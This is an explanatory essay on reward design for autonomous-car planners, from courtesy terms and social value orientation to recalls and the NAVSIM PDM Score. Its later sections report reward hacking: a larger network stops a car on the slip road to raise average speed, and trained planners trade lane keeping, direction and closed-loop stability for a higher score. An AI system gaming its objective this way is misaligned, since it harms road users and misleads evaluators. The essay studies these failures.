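A crash penalty that depends on the car's own speed can make the car stop hard in the middle of the junction. Cai and colleagues wrote such a penalty for cars driving among pedestrians. If the turning car continues at 6 m/s with a crash risk of 3%, the expected loss is 0.03 × 1,000 × (6² + 0.5) = 1,095 points. If it stops and the risk rises to 10%, the expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 50 points. Stopping therefore scores much better, although it makes a crash more than three times as likely. That is reasonable among pedestrians, who are unlikely to be badly hurt by walking into a stationary car. At a junction, however, most of the impact speed comes from the oncoming car, and the formula leaves out that car's speed.

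### Relying on the other driver's brakes

The crash risk in these sums depends on how the planner predicts the oncoming driver will respond. Suppose a turn would end in a crash half the time if that driver kept the same speed. A planner that assumes constant speed calculates a penalty of 50 points and waits. A planner with a better model of people may predict that 99% of drivers would brake. It estimates the risk at 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%, which is below the limit of 0.8%, and turns. The better forecast therefore leads the car to force someone to brake hard. The other driver's fright and lost time don't lower the reward unless it includes a term for them.

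Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner of this kind. Earlier planners mostly predicted where other cars would go and kept out of the way, which made them defensive. This one assumes that a human driver responds to the car's plan by maximising a reward inferred from examples of human driving. It then looks for the plan that earns the car the most reward, given the driver's predicted response. In simulation, the car merged in front of a driver to reach its goal faster and backed up slightly at an intersection to get the other driver to go first, though nobody had programmed either manoeuvre.

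The car backed up to let someone else through. Sadigh's thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), explains that the researchers added a reward term for the effect they wanted the car to have on the human driver. Ten people then drove against the car in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and significantly more of them crossed first when the reward included this term. With a different term, the car cut in front of people to slow them down, which also worked. The planner can evidently influence real drivers, and its reward determines whether they benefit.

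The same group's car also learned to inch forward at intersections. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, later described this line of work as producing cars that cut people off or inch forward to go first. In the original experiment, which Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, describe, the car inched forward to find out whether the other driver was paying attention. The planner kept a running estimate of the probability that the driver was attentive, and its reward included a bonus for reducing its uncertainty:

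bonus = uncertainty before the driver reacts − uncertainty after

Entropy measures the uncertainty and is highest when both possibilities are equally likely. If the planner starts by giving each possibility 50% and the driver's reaction moves one to 90%, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 and the bonus is about 0.37. The car can get this bonus by edging into the junction to provoke a reaction, because an attentive driver slows down and a distracted one does not. If it waits at the line, it learns little and gets almost no bonus.

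Eight people took part in a simulator test, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Probing distinguished the two states better than passive observation did, but the estimates were still far from certain. Averaged over both methods, the software's estimated probability that a driver was attentive was 66% for attentive drivers and 34% for distracted ones. When the car inched forward, attentive people tended to slow down and not cross. Sadigh summarises the resulting strategy as going ahead if the other driver is paying attention, and otherwise backing up to let the driver through. So although the bonus was for information, in practice careful drivers lost their turn. Sadigh and colleagues note that more work is needed to learn whether people would accept being probed like this.

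In the thesis, Sadigh also reports problems with the ordinary part of the reward, which balanced safety against reaching a goal. It sometimes led the car dangerously close to the human's vehicle, or even into collisions. The car also left the road at times and swayed within its lane. This is more direct evidence against a hand-written driving reward than most publications offer, though it comes from a simple simulator and Sadigh does not say how often these failures happened. She lists a longer planning horizon among the things the method would need on real roads.

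Later planners make the gamble explicit. *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) simulates an intersection without priority rules. When the planner ignores its own influence on the human, the car slows down to be ready for either outcome. With a model of how the human decides, the planner instead speeds up to signal that it intends to cross, which raises to 0.856 the predicted probability that the human gives way. It keeps a more abrupt manoeuvre ready for the remaining 0.144, or about one encounter in seven. The paper counts this assertiveness as an improvement in driving performance, though passengers who experience the abrupt manoeuvre might disagree.

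### Counting the harm to another driver

Sun and colleagues argue that better planning puts more pressure on the reward. A car that kept out of everyone's way could be selfish without much consequence, but a car that can predict and use people's reactions needs a reason to hold back. Their courtesy term supplies one:

total cost = own cost + courtesy weight × max(0, other driver's cost − other driver's cost in a baseline case)

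The other driver's cost is an estimate from the same ingredients as the car's own: safety, speed, comfort and distance to the goal. The baseline is the lowest cost the driver could achieve in a comparison case. Sun and colleagues propose three:

- The car is not there at all.
- The car is there only to help, and does whatever is best for the driver.
- The car continues what it was just doing, for example by keeping its speed.

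The courtesy term is never below zero, so it penalizes the car for making the other driver worse off than in the baseline but doesn't reward it for making the driver better off. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

The simulation used to test the courtesy term ran at one-tenth scale, with a speed limit of 1 m/s and a planning horizon of one second, just long enough to brake to a halt from that speed. In the left-turn scene, the selfish car turned at once and forced the oncoming driver to brake. The courteous car drove into the middle of the intersection, waited there until the driver had passed at a steady speed, and then completed its turn. All three baselines gave this result, because in each the driver would have crossed without slowing.

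In the lane-change simulations with both cars at 0.85 m/s (about 31 km/h at full scale), the selfish car merged into a small gap and the driver behind had to brake. As the courtesy weight rose, the car still merged in front but left a larger gap, until the driver could keep a constant speed. At the slightly higher speed of 0.9 m/s, the selfish car accelerated and cut in, while the courteous one slowed down and merged behind the driver.

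These results confirm that the courtesy term does what its formula implies, but not that people find the driving courteous, since the human driver was simulated too. The term also ignores anything missing from the cost function it uses. Most comfort terms omit the fear a driver feels on seeing a car edge into the road. If the cost function omits it too, the courtesy term adds no penalty for frightening the driver.

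### Who goes first depends on the baseline

In another simulation, the driver wants to turn right while the autonomous car approaches from the left, going straight. Suppose, for illustration, that going first costs the car 1 point and yielding costs it 3. The driver's cost is 2 if they can turn without delay and 6 if they have to wait. With a courtesy weight of 1, the totals are as follows.

| Baseline | Driver's cost in the baseline | Total if the car goes first | Total if the car yields | Who goes first |
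|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car absent | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 | The driver |
| Car fully helpful | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 + 0 = 3 | The driver |
| Car continues as before | 6 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 | The car |

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulation. The car slowed down and let the driver turn under either of the first two baselines, but it went first under the third. No courtesy weight would make it yield under that baseline, because the driver would have had to wait anyway. Going first therefore does no additional harm, and yielding earns no credit.

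The difference comes entirely from the rule that the term cannot fall below zero. Without that rule, yielding under the third baseline would score 3 + (2 − 6) = −1, and the car would yield there too. The rule hardly ever applies with the first two baselines, because a driver can rarely do better than with no car in the way, and never better than with a fully helpful one. Subtracting the baseline then takes the same amount off every plan and leaves their order unchanged. By Sun and colleagues' own formula, the first two baselines therefore produce the same choices as adding the other driver's whole cost. Sun and colleagues expect that adding the whole cost would make the car too cautious, and they give this as a reason for using a baseline.

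Choosing a baseline therefore means deciding what each driver is entitled to. If the driver turning right is joining a road with priority, most traffic laws would let the car go first, as the third baseline does. The first two make the car give up its priority whenever the courtesy weight exceeds 0.5. But the third baseline has a loophole in the left-turn scene, because the planner recalculates it at every step from what the car has just done. Once the car has begun to push into the junction, "continuing as before" means continuing to push in. The driver would have to brake in that comparison case too, so the braking no longer counts as harm. Defining the baseline by who has the right of way would close the loophole, though the definition would have to cover many traffic rules.

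### Courtesy in recorded driving

Sun and colleagues tested whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term, using recordings of traffic on Interstate 80 near Emeryville, California. They selected 153 lane changes to the left and used 100 of them to infer the weights of two cost functions, one with the courtesy term and one without. They then used each cost function to plan the other 53 lane changes and measured the average distance between the planned and real trajectories. The plans with the courtesy term were closer to the real trajectories and left more room for the driver behind.

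The courtesy term also improved the fit to the 100 training examples, but an extra adjustable weight nearly always does that, so the 53 new cases are the evidence that matters. They support the idea that drivers leave more room than a selfish cost function predicts. Drivers may do this out of kindness, but cutting in closely also risks being hit from behind, so the courtesy term may partly be making up for a crude safety term.

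The inferred weights are another reason for caution. Adding the courtesy term cut the weight on keeping to the speed limit from 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on jerk from 580 to 67,000. Both changed by a factor of more than 100, so the data evidently do not determine how much each term matters to people. An engineer should therefore hesitate to copy the inferred courtesy weight of 98,900 into a car. Sun and colleagues warn against relying on this method because people may want a car to be more courteous than the average driver. They suggest a higher courtesy weight, especially when the car carries no passengers.

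Highway lane changes also differ a lot from left turns. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) studied real left-turn encounters and estimated each driver's social preference. On its scale, zero is selfish, positive values are cooperative and negative values are competitive. When the turning driver yielded, the driver going straight, who had the right of way, averaged 0.02, which is almost selfish. The turning driver averaged 0.19 and so did most of the accommodating.

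Drivers who turned first fell into two groups, with averages of 0.27 and −0.34. The cooperative group took a straighter path through the turn, which moved the point of conflict away from the oncoming car. By this measure, these drivers were even more cooperative than the ones who yielded. A courtesy term could in principle reward such a path if the planner considers several shapes of turn, not just whether to go or wait.

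### Social value orientation

Many researchers set the balance between a car and other people with an angle, called social value orientation. The idea comes from social psychology, where it describes how much a person values other people's welfare relative to their own. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) gives the usual formula:

total = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

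At an angle φ of 0° only the car's own reward counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only the other person's counts. Dividing the formula by cos(φ) leaves the ranking of plans unchanged and gives own reward + tan(φ) × other's reward, so the angle is another way of writing a weight in a weighted sum. In the right-turn example, the car yields once tan(φ) exceeds 0.5, at about 27°. It yields at the same weight under either of the first two courtesy baselines.

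Unlike the courtesy term, this formula has no baseline and no floor, so a car can earn points by making someone better off than they would otherwise have been. It can also describe human drivers, some of whom can be expected to give way more readily than others. *Semi-Cooperative Planning in Mixed Human-Autonomous Environments* (Buckman, 2023) uses it both in planners for single cars and in a system that manages an intersection. That system starts with first-come, first-served reservations and swaps them according to the drivers' orientations.

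*Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) argues that the most socially beneficial angle lies somewhere between the two extremes. That leaves most of the range open, and the right angle probably varies from place to place, much as a metre of clearance matters more beside a child than beside a bin.

### Too much courtesy

A car that gives enough weight to other people may never go. Suppose that turning into any available gap at a busy junction would make an oncoming driver slow down slightly, lowering that driver's reward by 0.3 points. With a courtesy weight of 5, the car loses 1.5 points by turning, before counting any crash risk, but only 0.8 by waiting 8 seconds. A planner that looks only 8 seconds ahead will therefore wait for as long as the traffic lasts.

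Koev's *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn* (2026) gives experimental evidence of this paralysis. He trained cars for a simulated intersection on a mix of selfish, balanced and altruistic example drives, and steered the reward that the software inferred from them towards a chosen angle. The social part of the reward measured how much the car disrupted nearby vehicles.

| Target angle | Collisions | Arrivals | Ran out of time | Share of time spent stopped |
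|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (selfish) | 29% | 55% | 16% | 21% |
| 45° (balanced) | 23% | 46% | 32% | 33% |
| 90° (altruistic) | 11% | 1% | 88% | 71% |

Koev considers the balanced setting the most useful, because it has fewer collisions than the selfish one and still arrives fairly often. However, the balanced car had 0.50 collisions per arrival, only slightly fewer than the selfish car's 0.53. The altruistic car had about 11 collisions per arrival.

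The altruistic example drives came from a policy trained directly on the altruistic reward. That policy spent 62% of its time stopped and never arrived, yet it collided in 29% of runs, the same share as its selfish counterpart. All these collision rates are far too high for a real car, and the other drivers were simulated, so the useful finding is the direction of the trade-off. Koev also notes that his social term covers only vehicles, not pedestrians or cyclists.

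Extending the courtesy term to the drivers waiting behind might cure the paralysis, but it can make the car far more dangerous to oncoming traffic unless the crash penalty grows along with the courtesy weight. If three drivers behind each lose 0.8 points during the 8-second wait, a courtesy weight of 5 adds 5 × 2.4 = 12 points to the penalty for waiting, for a total of 12.8. The penalty for turning is still 1.5 points plus 100 times the crash risk, so the car will turn at any risk below 11.3%, compared with 0.8% for the car with no courtesy term.

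Sun and colleagues studied courtesy towards only one driver, and acknowledge that a road with many people is harder. One of their simulations shows why. The car was stuck behind an obstacle on a two-way road, with an oncoming driver approaching and another vehicle behind. The courtesy term covered only the oncoming driver, so with a high enough weight the car reversed to block the vehicle behind and let the oncoming driver pass undisturbed. They concede that this may not be practical on real roads.

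People may also take advantage of a car that always gives way. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* treats stepping out in front of an automated car as a decision in which pedestrians weigh the drawbacks against the benefits. If the car is sure to stop, they risk little, and the main drawback left is breaking a social rule. In the paper's virtual-reality experiment, participants delivered pizza through city traffic under varying urgency and social pressures, with either automated or human-driven cars. In one part, they could signal to a human driver to stop, which worked only half the time. That uncertainty protects human drivers from being exploited, and a courtesy term that makes a car yield predictably removes it.

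This objection has some force against a car that yields to everyone, but less against the courtesy term with the third baseline, which lets the car keep going when it was already on course to go first. A designer could also make the car less courteous to people who break the rules, as long as the safety term still protects them fully. Timidity causes problems for polite drivers too. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* notes that drivers can be misunderstood or cause annoyance by being too conservative as well as too aggressive.

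### Two recalls

Official reports of real cars in trouble at intersections rarely include what the planner was maximising. In the Cruise crash of June 2022, a driverless car wrongly predicted an oncoming car's path and stopped in the middle of a left turn. Shepardson (2022) reported for Reuters that two people were injured. According to Cruise, a safety feature called the reflexive planner braked the car. The company says the car had to choose between two risks and took the one that seemed less likely to end in a serious collision.

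This resembles the earlier example of the half-crossed car, where both stopping and continuing are dangerous. But the filing mentions no reward, weights or courtesy term. In it, Cruise blames a wrong prediction and the other driver, whom the police considered most at fault. Cruise suspended left turns of this kind across its fleet until it updated the software, and says the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), an earlier version of the filing, adds that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had suggested a recall as the way to inform the public.

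Cruise had one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, a rate of about 0.0008%. That is roughly a thousandth of the risk that a car following the illustrative reward at the start of this section would take, although Cruise's figure covers only this type of incident and is based on a single event.

In December 2025, Zoox recalled 332 vehicles because they sometimes crossed lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), which Zoox submitted, describes a robotaxi that made a wide right turn in August 2025, moved partly into the opposite lane and stopped there for a time in front of oncoming traffic. By early December the company had found 62 unnecessary crossings, none of which led to a collision. Zoox attributes them to causes including double-parked vehicles that the software had mislabelled, unexpected route changes,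 and poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic.

A courtesy term would encourage a car to keep an intersection clear for others. A Zoox spokesperson told TechCrunch that a car trying not to block an intersection at a red light might stop in a crosswalk instead, which the company described as common among human drivers but below its own standards. Stopping there helps cross traffic but obstructs pedestrians. However, the recall report doesn't mention a reward, and it attributes the problem to how the cars carried out these manoeuvres. It is therefore unclear whether the planner gave cross traffic too much weight or its priorities were sensible but badly carried out.

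## What happens when a planner is trained to raise its score

Most of the rewards examined so far came from single research teams, but many teams now train and compare their planners on one shared formula, the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDM Score). *NAVSIM* (2024) made it the basis of the NAVSIM benchmark, which is built from recordings of real city driving. The score is named after a rule-based planner that had already used the formula as its objective for choosing among candidate trajectories.

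In each scene, the planner receives sensor data, the car's own speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It returns a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulator drives a model of the car along that trajectory while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and then calculates

PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

| Part | What it measures | Values |
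|---|---|---|
| NC | No at-fault collision | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for a stationary object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC | Staying on the drivable area | 0 or 1 |
| TTC | Time to collision if everyone kept their speed and heading | 0 if it ever falls below a threshold, otherwise 1 |
| C | Comfort | 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits, otherwise 0 |
| EP | Progress, as a share of what a reference planner could safely achieve | 0 to 1 |

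NC and DAC are gates. If either is 0, the whole score is 0, whatever the car gained elsewhere.

Suppose a cautious plan makes 70% of the possible progress and gets 1 on every other part. It scores (5 + 2 + 3.5)/12 = 0.875. A faster plan that makes full progress and barely passes every threshold scores 12/12 = 1, because the formula gives the cautious plan no credit for the extra room it leaves. If the faster plan dips below the time-to-collision threshold, it scores (2 + 5)/12 ≈ 0.58, and the cautious plan scores higher. Training on this score therefore rewards a planner for staying above the threshold but not for staying well above it.

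The gates correct one fault of the older rewards. A car that makes progress and then hits someone scores 0, while a car that stands still scores 7/12, or about 0.58. But a planner can still raise its average score by accepting a very high crash risk. If the faster plan has a probability r of hitting another road user, its average score is 1 − r, which beats the 0.875 of a risk-free cautious plan as long as r is below 12.5%, or one crash in eight four-second attempts. Averaging is reasonable for comparing planners, but once a planner trains on the average, the average also determines how much risk is worth taking.

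Human drivers average 0.948 on the benchmark's test scenes. They score almost perfectly on everything except progress, where they average 0.875, so a planner can outscore them only by making more progress.

The score also ignores stop signs and traffic lights, and *NAVSIM* does not count the car as at fault when another vehicle hits it from behind. The Cruise car that stopped in the middle of a left turn in June 2022 would probably have passed the collision gate.

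### The extended score

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, use a longer formula that fills some of these gaps:

Extended PDM Score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

The new gates check that the car drives in the permitted direction (DDC) and obeys traffic lights (TLC). Lane keeping (LK) penalises driving too far from the lane centre for too long, except at intersections (*DriveVLA-M0*, 2026). History comfort (HC) applies the comfort limits to the car's recent motion and its plan together. Extended comfort (EC) compares consecutive plans and fails them if their acceleration or jerk differs too much. The cautious plan now scores 14.5/16, or about 0.91, because progress makes up a smaller share of the total.

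The extended score also ignores a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too. This avoids penalising a planner for briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle, but it may also ignore bad driving by the planner when the recorded driver made the same mistake.

Cao and colleagues test each planner in two stages. The planner first plans from the recorded scene, then from computer-generated views of the same place that start from slightly different positions and speeds. The second stage tests whether the planner can recover from its own small errors. The views closest to where the first plan ended count most, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores. Across 83 planners, a reduced version of this test explained about 80% of the variation in scores from a full simulation, compared with 70% for the best single-stage test.

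The original score remains in wide use. *ReactDrive* (2026), from November, still uses it with the default weights and reports driving direction separately.

### How a planner trains on the score

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) adds a reward stage after imitation because a recording contains only one of several acceptable ways to drive through a scene, and imitation penalises the others. This stage further trains the planning part of the system on rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress, with a separate reward for staying close to the recorded trajectory.

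*NoRD* (Rawal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used the PDM Score itself as the reward. The planner, also called NoRD, produces a group of trajectories for the same scene. The training algorithm scores each one and makes those above the group's average more likely. The usual version of this algorithm also divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of scores within the group.

That division can make a trivial improvement count for more than avoiding a crash. Suppose four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0 because two of them crash. The average and the spread are both 0.5, so each safe attempt gets a signal of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1. If four attempts at an easier scene score 0.92, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.88, the spread is about 0.014 and the best attempt gets (0.92 − 0.90)/0.014 ≈ 1.4. Rawal and colleagues found that the usual algorithm raised NoRD's score only from 76.7 to 77.2 out of 100, while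 leaving out the division raised it to 85.6. Both runs used the same reward, so the poor result came from the optimiser.

*CARE-Drive* (November 2026) trains a planner on the PDM Score and tests an extra reward for progress that depends on passing safety checks. At its best setting, the extra reward added 0.1 points out of 100.

### What a stronger optimiser does to a wrong reward

Goodhart's law predicts that gains in score will eventually stop meaning better driving. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by giving increasingly capable software the same flawed rewards. In one simulation, the software controlled cars joining a motorway among others that followed a model of human driving. The aim was short average journey times with little acceleration, but the software was rewarded for high average speed.

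Smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 m/s and would slow to 27 m/s to let another car in. If that car merges at the same speed, the average speed is 27 m/s. If it stays stopped on the slip road, the average is (20 × 30 + 0)/21 ≈ 28.6 m/s. Stopping therefore earns a higher reward, even though the people in the stopped car never arrive.

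Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in four settings: traffic, epidemic policy, a video game and insulin dosing. With five of the rewards, more capable software did worse by the true measure, and with four of those five the decline was sudden. Three of the four sudden declines were in traffic. The remaining traffic reward penalised acceleration too little but caused no such decline, so a wrong weight doesn't always matter.

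In most of the settings, the flawed reward and the true one were positively correlated, so a designer could confirm the correlation and still miss the problem. Testing a weak planner also gives little assurance about a stronger one, because the harmful strategy may appear only once the planner is capable enough to find it.

The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. On the motorway task with the speed reward, their three detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one between 53% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

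### Planners before and after optimisation

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of damage in planners that optimise the PDM Score or a similar score. On the benchmark's test scenes, they compared published versions of the planners from before and after optimisation.

Most of the planners in the table below were trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. GTRS-Dense was instead trained to predict scores, and TOAD leaves its network unchanged but searches for higher-scoring trajectories while driving. All figures range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

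| Planner | PDM Score | Extended score | Lane keeping | Driving direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.834 → 0.854 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.980 → 0.967 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.842 → 0.859 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.980 → 0.974 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.854 → 0.873 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.987 → 0.985 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.852 → 0.855 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.981 → 0.968 |
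| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.715 → 0.812 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.946 → 0.963 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | 0.876 → 0.879 | 0.875 → 0.866 | 0.985 → 0.981 |
| TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.893 → 0.890 | 0.849 → 0.840 | 0.969 → 0.965 |

The changes in TOAD's PDM Score, Qwen-Drive's driving direction, and the extended scores of DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Dense are each too small to distinguish from chance.

The pattern is clearest in ReCogDrive-2B, whose PDM Score rose from 0.863 to 0.905 while its lane-keeping score fell from 0.860 to 0.802. Each scene either passes or fails lane keeping, so failures rose from 14% of scenes to about 20%. The extra failures don't prove that it drove worse, because a car may leave the lane centre to give a cyclist more room. But it also drove against the permitted direction more often, which is harder to justify.

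### Wrong-way driving

The original PDM Score gives driving direction no weight. To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues shifted trajectories that followed the correct lane sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres, keeping the speed the same. They kept 42 pairs in which the shifted car drove against traffic but matched the original on collisions, road departures, time to collision and comfort, and made nearly equal progress.

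The shifted cars travelled 8.8 metres the wrong way on average, yet the average score changed by only 0.00002. Adding direction to the weighted average with a weight of 2 would have lowered the score by 0.16, and making it a gate would have lowered it by 0.80. A wrong-way car can pass the collision gate because the other vehicles only replay recorded movements, and there may be none that reach it within the four seconds.

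The same gap affected TOAD's search. On a set of harder scenes, one round of search raised the PDM Score of the candidate with the highest predicted score by 0.008 but lowered its driving-direction score from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD also penalises discomfort and straying too far from the original plan, so it does not always use that candidate. The trajectories it did use kept to the correct direction more often. When Zhu and colleagues tested a version of TOAD whose objective included direction, search no longer reduced compliance with the correct direction. That version also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that adding a missing term can help.

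### Comfort limits that almost every plan passes

Comfort failed in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations, or 0.14%. The limits are loose, allowing braking at up to 4.05 m/s² and forward jerk of up to 4.13 m/s³. A car can therefore go from coasting to braking at 4 m/s² over one second and still pass, although that counts as terrible on the comfort scale of de Winkel and colleagues. One of the six comfort checks can't fail, because the simulator's motion model always reports a sideways acceleration of zero.

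So many different plans pass that the score often cannot distinguish between them. One version of DiffusionDrive produced 800 candidate plans per scene, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several tied for the top score. On average, about 147 were tied, including both steady plans and ones that swung from side to side.

Training can make a ride rougher with little effect on the comfort score. After reinforcement learning, Plan-R1, a planner for a different benchmark called nuPlan, had a higher overall score and almost the same comfort score, but its average peak forward jerk rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ in recorded traffic and from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³ in traffic that reacted to it. Passengers might not have minded, since those in the track test by Horn and colleagues rated braking with a jerk of 1.0 m/s³ highly. The comfort term's loose limits would be more worrying if training pushed the jerk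 much closer to them.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the pass-or-fail comfort score with three continuous ones. Under these scores, the newer version of DiffusionDrive kept 65% to 98% of its advantage over the older one, so the pass-or-fail thresholds account for only part of its gain.

### Rough plans and a smooth controller

In the simulator, a tracking controller works out the steering and acceleration needed to follow the plan. The score is based on the resulting motion, which does not match the plan exactly. Because the controller smooths out abrupt changes, a rough plan can receive the same score as a smooth one.

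After training, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak forward acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². In one scene, a DiffusionDrive plan that visibly wavered from side to side scored 0.979, while the human driver scored 0.878. Zhu and colleagues smoothed such plans, which removed 70% to 74% of the variation in heading changes but changed the average score by less than 0.01.

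This isn't necessarily a fault, since real cars also have controllers, and passengers feel the car's motion rather than the plan. Zhu and colleagues accept that a planner and a controller may work well together. But a score obtained with one controller may not hold with another.

A planner can also produce smooth individual plans that are inconsistent with one another. Zhu and colleagues ran the full two-stage test, which compares consecutive plans. In the first stage, ReCogDrive-8B's extended comfort fell from 0.769 to 0.204 after training, and Qwen-Drive's fell from 0.813 to 0.342. The combined scores of these two planners and ReCogDrive-2B did not clearly change, because better progress and fewer road departures offset the loss.

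Researchers have also begun to change the score before training on it. *HAD* (2026) argues that a single combined reward can encourage reward hacking, and calculates a separate signal for each safety measure. But it still adds these signals together with fixed weights, and separating the measures does not add any that are missing. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different benchmark, which checks the car's position only at three and five seconds. A planner could drift between those times without losing points, so the paper's training reward checks the position every second.

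### When a training gain becomes a loss

In the single-stage benchmark, a planner makes one plan per scene and never has to plan again from where that plan leads. In a closed-loop test, the car moves, and the planner receives new images from the car's new position and plans again. Zhu and colleagues ran such a test on 288 scenes, chosen because another planner had failed in similar ones. Each run lasted four seconds, with a new plan every half second.

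They executed the plans in two ways. One used the tracking controller, and the other, called playback, moved the car exactly to where the plan put it half a second later, at the planned speed. Everything else was the same, including the first plan in every scene.

| Planner | Change in PDM Score with the controller | Change with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
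| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

Whether reinforcement learning made Qwen-Drive safer depended on how the simulator carried out its plans. With the controller, the number of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 66 to 27 after training. With playback, it rose from 26 to 111.

The difference comes from repeatedly giving the planner its own earlier choices as the new starting point, not from individual plans. When Zhu and colleagues kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole four seconds, switching from the controller to playback changed the trained planner's score by only 0.005.

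The car can speed up even when each plan includes a slowdown, because a new plan replaces the slower speed before the car reaches it. In an earlier set of playback runs, about 83% of the trained planner's plans slowed the car between half a second and one second ahead, but the next plan raised that slower speed by 2.2 m/s on average. Suppose a plan calls for 6 m/s in half a second and 5.5 m/s half a second later. Once the car reaches 6 m/s, a new plan replaces the 5.5 with 7.7, so the car speeds up by 1.7 m/s in half a second. Before reinforcement learning, the next plan lowered the planned speed slightly on average.

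In one scene, the version of Qwen-Drive trained to raise its score approached a junction at 4.9 m/s (about 18 km/h). Over eight updates, it kept replacing planned slowdowns with higher speeds until it reached 17.1 m/s (about 62 km/h) and left the road, scoring 0. The version trained only by imitation stopped at first, then continued towards the same junction and scored 0.814. In a longer run, the imitation version took 12 seconds to cover roughly the distance the first version had covered in four, and it was then travelling at 3.3 m/s and still on the road.

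Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose this scene from 19 with a similar pattern, but the trained planner finished more than 2 m/s faster than it started in 249 of 287 scenes, compared with 26 for the earlier version.

A real car cannot follow every plan exactly, so the test with the controller is probably closer to how Qwen-Drive would behave on a road. Its improvement in that test therefore gives a more reassuring picture than the playback result alone. But the controller is also a simple model, and the playback runs show a tendency to speed up that a benchmark with one plan per scene cannot detect. Even with the controller, the trained planner revised its speeds upward by 0.58 m/s on average. Zhu and colleagues have not established which part of the controller's smoothing prevents the failure, and they caution that four-second runs on difficult scenes do not show what would happen on real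 roads.

### Why NoRD improved

NoRD was also trained on the PDM Score, but it improved on nearly everything Zhu and colleagues measured. Its plans became smoother, it stayed in its lane and drove in the correct direction more often, and its gain held under both methods of execution.

NoRD started from a much lower score than the others, so it had more ordinary mistakes to correct. It also builds its trajectories from a set of 2,048 half-second pieces of recorded human driving. This limits the strange movements it can try, although the pieces can still add up to a bad drive. Zhu and colleagues consider both explanations possible, but testing the second would require training the same planner with and without the restriction.

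NoRD's progress score rose by 0.09, although its planned trajectories became slightly slower and shorter. A plan that fails a gate gets no credit for progress, and the share of plans that passed rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Among those that passed, average progress stayed at about 0.85. NoRD therefore gained progress points by crashing and leaving the road less often, which people would want.

### Does the score predict longer drives?

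The strongest evidence for the PDM Score comes from comparisons between planners. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight planners on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short simulated routes. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

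The PDM Score and Bench2Drive rankings of eight planners agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. A planner that does well on the PDM Score is therefore likely to do well on Bench2Drive too, though the sample is small and repeated runs of the same planner can differ by about 5 points out of 100. An older measure, the distance between the planned and recorded trajectories, had no reliable relationship with closed-loop results in a separate set of seven planners.

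Among the parts of the score, progress predicted the closed-loop ranking best, at 0.83, and avoiding collisions predicted it least well, at 0.45. Collisions still matter, but all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 for avoiding them, so those scores barely separate the planners. A simpler formula, NC × DAC × EP, predicted the ranking as well as the full score. That is a poor reason to drop time to collision and comfort from a reward, because the planners may do well on those terms only because they counted toward the score.

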